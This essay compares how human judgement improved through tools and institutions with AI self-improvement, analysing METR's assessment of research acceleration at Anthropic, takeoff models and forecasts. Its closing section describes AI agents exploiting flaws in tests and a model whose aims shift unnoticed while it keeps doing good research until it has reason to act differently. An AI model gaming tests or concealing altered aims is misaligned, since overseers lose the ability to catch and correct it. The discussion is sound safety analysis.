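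Forecasting gives an unusually objective measure of judgement because forecasts can be checked against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a single forecast is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in tournaments that ran for four years.

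To see how much that is, take someone who always gives the likelier outcome a 70% chance and is right 70% of the time. Their average score is

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

An improvement of 6% to 11% would be like becoming someone who assigns a probability of 73% to 75% and is right that often. This is a good result for an hour's work, but a hundred more hours would not produce a hundred times the improvement.

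### Tools and institutions

Training was only one reason the best forecasters won. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list five reasons for their group's success: finding talented forecasters, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best ones together, and combining everyone's forecasts with algorithms. Only training is meant to improve how an individual reasons, while the rest select or organise people.

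Combining forecasts can improve accuracy even if nobody's judgement gets better. Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. An averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts.

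Writing and mathematics add much more to what a person can do. A child who knows long multiplication can multiply two eight-digit numbers with a pencil. This takes 64 single-digit multiplications, and almost no adult can do it in their head. Writing also lets other people check the work. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of calculating by hand. Everything after the 527th digit was wrong, but nobody found the mistake for about 70 years, until D. F. Ferguson used a different formula and got different digits.

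Experiments can correct errors that an honest, intelligent person would not notice alone. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, and many other scientists reported seeing its effects. The next year the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed an essential prism from the experiment. The observers went on reporting the same readings. Because Wood had changed the apparatus without changing what they expected to see, he could tell that the readings depended on expectation, which careful observation alone had not revealed.

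Peer review, in which other scientists read a paper before a journal accepts it, is a weaker check. In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers spotted two of the weaknesses on average.

### The replication crisis

Science can also fail to correct itself for a long time, as psychology did because its journals preferred positive results. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. Their experiments detect half of the right ideas and, by the usual statistical standard, support 5% of the wrong ones. If journals publish only the positive results, they publish 50 true findings and 45 false ones. If researchers can also try several analyses and report whichever works, they might support 20% of the wrong ideas, and the journals would publish 180 false findings alongside the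 50 true ones.

This resembles reward hacking, although most of the researchers had no intention of cheating. Their careers depended on publishing, so they learned to produce results that journals would accept. There were warning signs as early as 1959, when Theodore Sterling looked at 294 articles in psychology journals that used statistical tests of this kind. He found that 286 reported a positive result, which is more often than anyone is right about new ideas.

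More than half a century later, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 published psychology studies, 97 of which had reported a statistically significant effect. In 2015, the group reported that only 35 of those 97 effects had appeared again and that the average effect was half its original size. If all the original findings had been accurate, the group would have expected about 89 to appear again.

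A failed repeat doesn't prove the original was wrong, because chance or a small difference in method can also make a repeat fail. The studies came from only three journals, so the figures don't apply to science as a whole. But differences in method are unlikely to explain a shortfall of more than 50 successful repeats.

Psychologists had created the problem themselves, and they found it without becoming more intelligent. They responded by changing their procedures. Many now register their plans before collecting data, use larger samples and share their results in full. Some journals accept a study before its results are known, so publication doesn't depend on a positive result.

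People don't always use better methods when they are available. Eriksson and colleagues point out that statisticians had known for half a century about the flaw that inflated estimates of the benefits of higher education. Gobet and Sala complain that a group of 48 brain-training researchers stayed optimistic after meta-analyses had found no general benefit. Meta-analyses can also be wrong. One from 2023 concluded that attempts to correct false beliefs about science mostly fail, but Butler, DeGutis and colleagues challenged it in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

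### Two readings of the same record

Those who share Deutsch's view that people can understand anything see this history as evidence that a general mind doesn't need a new design to improve. People with brains like ours once made stone tools, and people now build quantum computers. They made this progress by criticising their ideas and building better ways to catch mistakes. On this view, brain training fails because it exercises the brain itself, while the useful changes are in what people know.

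Yudkowsky and others who expect an intelligence explosion draw almost the opposite lesson. People achieved all this without being able to redesign their brains, and the poor results of brain training show how little access they had to their brains' workings. A mind that could copy, edit, rerun and measure itself would not have to spend decades building institutions to get around its weaknesses.

The record isn't enough to decide between them, because it contains no case of a general intelligence that could redesign itself. It does show that a fixed design can support a great deal of progress, more than many people would have guessed from the design alone, but not that progress can continue without limit. Research by Bloom and colleagues suggests that people have kept up the pace partly by adding more and more researchers. How much of the human experience applies to AI depends on how software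 differs from a brain.

### Where software differs from a brain

A person takes about 20 years to become an expert, and that expertise is lost when they die. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, and each copy keeps what the original learned. This difference between people and models favours faster improvement in AI more clearly than any other.

Software can edit parts of itself that a brain can't reach, but this helps only if it can tell good changes from bad ones. The Qwen model that edited its own weights did better afterwards, but smaller models damaged themselves. Lobotomies, which cut connections in the front of the brain, also did harm. Surgeons still performed tens of thousands of them, and the operation's inventor won a Nobel Prize in 1949, because doctors judged the results by how calm patients became.

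Researchers can't observe the same child both with and without an extra year of school, so they rely on changes in the law and school-entry dates, and their estimates of the effect range from 1 to 5 IQ points. With software, they can run matched-branch tests in which every branch starts from the same state, which makes self-improvement easier to study and steer. This advantage shrinks when each run is expensive, as in AIDE².

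A rising test score can be a poor guide to how much general ability has improved. Psychologists have a century of data from millions of people on the Flynn effect, the long-term rise in IQ scores, yet they still disagree about how much general ability changed. AI benchmarks have the same weakness. Researchers can give an AI system thousands of tests in a day and examine its internal activity while it works, but taking more measurements does little to solve the problem.

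People became less overconfident when they found out immediately where they had gone wrong. Feedback in real life is usually slower. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* gives the example of choosing a career, where feedback arrives about 20 years too late. An AI gets quick feedback on code and proofs, so it should improve fastest there. It still has to wait, as people do, to learn whether a drug is safe or a research programme was worth starting.

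The largest human gains came from inventing writing, mathematics and experiments. AI models already have these because they learned from what people wrote, so they can't gain from inventing them again. This is a reason not to expect AI progress to repeat the most dramatic parts of human history. An AI could still use these inventions much faster than people do, or invent something comparable that nobody has thought of.

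**Variety.** Copying is much less helpful for catching errors, because identical copies of a model share its flaws. The panels of AI judges showed that models from different companies also share many flaws. In the human examples, the people who repeated the 100 psychology studies had different training from the original researchers and no stake in the studies' success, and Ferguson found Shanks's mistake by using a different formula.

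Human research also changes as new people replace established ones. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that when eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had never worked with them began to publish more in those scientists' fields. A successful model doesn't have to be retired, and its developers may train the next one on its output, so its errors could persist for longer. A company could guard against this by keeping human critics and models with different training, and rewarding them for finding faults. This would slow progress, because the critics would sometimes reject good ideas too.

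## What the speed-up inside AI companies says about takeoff

An AI company, including its staff, can also count as a self-improving system. It can change everything from the harness to the training method, and it uses the most capable models in existence. If self-improvement is speeding up anywhere, the speed-up should appear in AI companies first.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evaluator METR has examined such a loop more closely than any other outsider. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly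 Redacted*, 2026).

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. After weighing all this and evidence METR couldn't publish, most of its team settled on "about twice as fast" but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index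 points a year, which needn't be twice the gain in useful ability.

If one unusually good model raised the score and progress then continued at its old pace, the average since October 2025 would also look faster, even though the loop was no stronger. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that such a jump, at Claude Mythos, could explain the scores of the public models alone. It doesn't explain the scores of the unreleased models, which kept climbing quickly. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also match a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A lasting acceleration therefore looks likely, but its size depends on how much of the rise came from one model.

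METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Progress can accelerate sharply even without AI improving itself. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress have sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models jumped ahead of others and then improved two to three times as fast, and the first ones came out in 2024, before AI was doing much AI research.

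Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help competitors speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

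In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, a qualification that readers of the public version did not see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed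 in current ones.

### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well they judge such work.

AI can't double the pace of the work just by leading a quarter of it. If that quarter took no time and everything else went on as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. If METR is right, most of the benefit must come from AI helping with work that people still lead. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

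Until recently, people seemed likely to keep the job of choosing which experiments to run, and AI agents did badly at it in the summer 2026 test that Salvaggio described. Jaffe and Sherburn got a different result in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and draw the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by the 24 human experts they recruited, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, eight tasks can't establish whether a model would choose equally well when a single experiment uses a large share of a company's chips.

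METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two generations of model more cleanly. In this pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This resembles a matched-branch test with a person in each branch. It shows that a better model can make people better at improving AI, at least on one task with an easily measured result.

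In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. In a second set of measurements, published in November, OpenAI's agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

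Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to argue against forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks. The usual measure is the longest task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with at least 80% success. For the same models, benchmarks suggest tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents manage in real work at the company, and 41 times as long as Google's do. For the start of September, the benchmark method gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes.

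Part of the gap may exist because some real tasks are impossible or because Anthropic is well ahead of both companies, two objections that Naam discusses. A researcher can also start ten agents and use only the results that work, so an agent that often fails can still save a lot of time. Naam's figures are a strong reason to doubt that AI is close to running a laboratory alone, but they don't measure how much AI speeds up the people who run one.

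### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that AI can double overall progress only if it speeds up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add together. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply three halves of the old total instead of one half, so they must improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
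2. Better algorithms come from research labour $L$ and from experiments, which need compute $C$. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to $L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$. With $C$ on its old path, a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up of labour at about 10, with wide uncertainty.

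Cotra compares the speed-up to living in a time warp, where a researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. The extra time is more useful than having ten times as many staff, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate work.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In July, Kwa (2026) had used a different method, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line of code was as useful and concise as before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed.

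The answer of 10 is sensitive to the second step. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 3.5 to 7.4 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes 10 to 39 times as much. If experiments also received twice as much compute as the old trend would have given them, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 times falls to 2 to 4.5 times.

If the labour figure is large, AI would already be doing an enormous amount of useful research work, more than most forecasters expected. But if ten times the labour has only doubled the pace of progress, most of the extra labour is being wasted, and adding still more may be just as hard to turn into progress.

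### Davidson's loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating in an intelligence explosion. Reactions to METR's assessment often treated these as a single question.

The second question depends on a loop with three stages:

- **More capable models supply more research labour.** Two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have brought a very large increase in labour, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did.
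- **More labour produces more total research effort.** This fails if researchers are left waiting for experiments. Davidson has become only slightly more confident in it.
- **More effort produces more capable models.** Some of the recent gains came because progress had become easier and not because anyone put in more work. Davidson counts this as modest evidence that effort pays off better than he had thought.

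These judgements depend on one another, because someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour still has to explain why progress sped up. Perhaps research became more productive, which would strengthen the last stage, or perhaps Anthropic hired faster or ran many more experiments. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

While AI is taking over work from people, progress can accelerate simply because the automated share of the work is growing. That source of acceleration ends when there is nothing left to automate. After that, whether progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on whether the returns parameter $r$ is above 1, which a company that still relies on people can't observe directly. METR's result is therefore compatible with $r$ above or below 1.

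Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way". He adds that full automation would make AI progress much faster even if progress didn't keep accelerating.

### Can researchers make up for scarce experiments?

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If labour $L$ and compute $C$ matter equally at the start, a standard formula for total research effort is

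$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes the one in Cotra's second step. Above 1, labour can stand in for missing compute, and effort can grow without limit. Below 1, fixed compute sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can break. Starting from $L = C = 1$ and holding compute fixed gives:

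| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the rows for 1 and 0.8 differ by less than a fifth, which is far too little to detect in data as noisy as METR's. Yet effort can grow without limit in the row for 1, while it stops at 16 in the row for 0.8. Present measurements can therefore provide evidence against a severe bottleneck, but they can't rule out one that appears later.

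Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated $\sigma$ in 2025, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute alike, they found that labour could easily substitute for it. They then accounted for the growing size of the leading models by measuring compute as the number of experiments a company could run near that size. In this version labour and compute were complements, with little room for substitution. A software-only explosion is possible under the first model but not the second, and which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

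Davidson thinks METR's finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too. An earlier version of his post made the stronger claim that the finding ruled this view out. He still finds it plausible that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether even the extreme view has failed a test. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is research compute. In this model, tripling both makes progress three times as fast, but tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast. After accounting for the added compute, Tadepalli attributes less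 than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not necessarily in compute for experiments. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how much it spends on each. AI can fairly be credited with any extra experiments a company paid for to keep up with it, but a software-only explosion would have to work without the extra chips.

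Better judgement would ease the bottleneck. If a model gets as much from one experiment as a person gets from 2.3, that is like having 2.3 times the compute for that part of the work. This is why *TasteVal* matters more here than another coding benchmark would.

Judgement helps less if the best ideas work only at large scale. Suppose a new training method needs four times as much compute as the old one in small tests, but that ratio halves with every hundredfold increase in scale. The two methods need equal compute when the model is 10,000 times as large, and the new one needs half as much at a million times. Researchers limited to small experiments would probably reject it. If much algorithmic progress is like this, even excellent AI researchers would have to wait for larger training runs. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck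 that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson treats this as only slight evidence against the problem, since METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### The forecasts

METR's assessment changed some forecasts dramatically. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, combined METR's two main guesses and estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

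Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gives 2027, and so does extending Anthropic's figures on automation. Extending the staff's reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that match the present 1.7, but later dates when those futures must also match a slower pace in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use the same company's data. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and look for the reason, but reach no firm conclusion. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

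Other forecasters concentrate on different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
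| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Cotra's essay gives the most extreme figure, superintelligence within a year, but presents it as what a naive extrapolation implies if the acceleration compounds. Erdil is the clearest dissenter, yet in a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November he gave a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, which is remarkably high for a sceptic. The dispute is now more about how likely a fast takeoff is than about whether it is possible.

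### The takeoff each view predicts

People who think each self-improvement speeds up the next expect the fastest takeoff. They predict that once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency will take less time than the last, and AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years. They would also expect a speed-up before then, like the present one. A proper test would be whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation while the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

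People who expect diminishing returns can accept a burst of progress as AI takes over the work, followed by a slowdown as ideas and experiments run short. Takeoff would then last longer, but progress could still be very fast even as it slows. Naam's data suggest a slower start than this, because AI would have to become far more reliable at messy work before full automation could begin.

Deutsch's view gives little indication of when a takeoff might happen. On his account, the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people with better tools, and a true general intelligence would first require a new understanding of creativity. His theory also implies that no takeoff would end in a mind whose ideas people could never understand. But it allows for machines that produce ideas faster than anyone can read them, and a takeoff of that kind would leave people with no more control than any other takeoff would.

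If self-modification can't stay reliable, takeoff might end in several ways. The hidden bugs Yampolskiy describes could make a system break down partway. Salib expects AIs to stop improving themselves near the human level because they can't trust their successors. In Ellen's argument, a takeoff could run its full course and turn out badly for people long afterwards.

### Slower without being safer

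A self-improvement loop that makes mistakes should take longer to get out of hand, because the mistakes slow it down. In Burtsev's model, they can end the acceleration altogether. A company whose agents write faulty code, exploit flaws in tests or misread experiments will use much of its compute discovering these errors.

However, people notice most of the faults that slow research. They fix or replace a model that can't write working code, for example. But if a model's aims have shifted slightly, it may go on doing excellent research, and the company's output won't suffer until the model has a reason to act differently.

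Unreliable self-improvement can be both slower and more dangerous. Suppose AI needs 20 real improvements to reach some dangerous level of ability, and every accepted change has a 1% chance of altering its aims without anyone noticing. If every accepted change is a real improvement, the chance of at least one such change in aims is 18%. If poor evaluation lets through one useless change for every real improvement, the system needs 40 changes to reach the same level, which takes longer and raises the chance to 33%.

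Careful checking also slows progress, because strict checks reject some good ideas. A company that fell behind could regain its acceleration by checking less, and for a while its results would look better.

Delay is valuable because some faults take time to appear, visible failures keep people involved, and researchers could use another five years to work on alignment. But the benefit depends on someone outside the loop knowing what is happening and being able to act on it. Brinsa points out that an unreleased model can be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the model before it. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to form a judgement, and the company redacted most of the evidence that mattered. If takeoff took three years instead of one but outsiders learned of each step a year late, they would lose much of the extra time.
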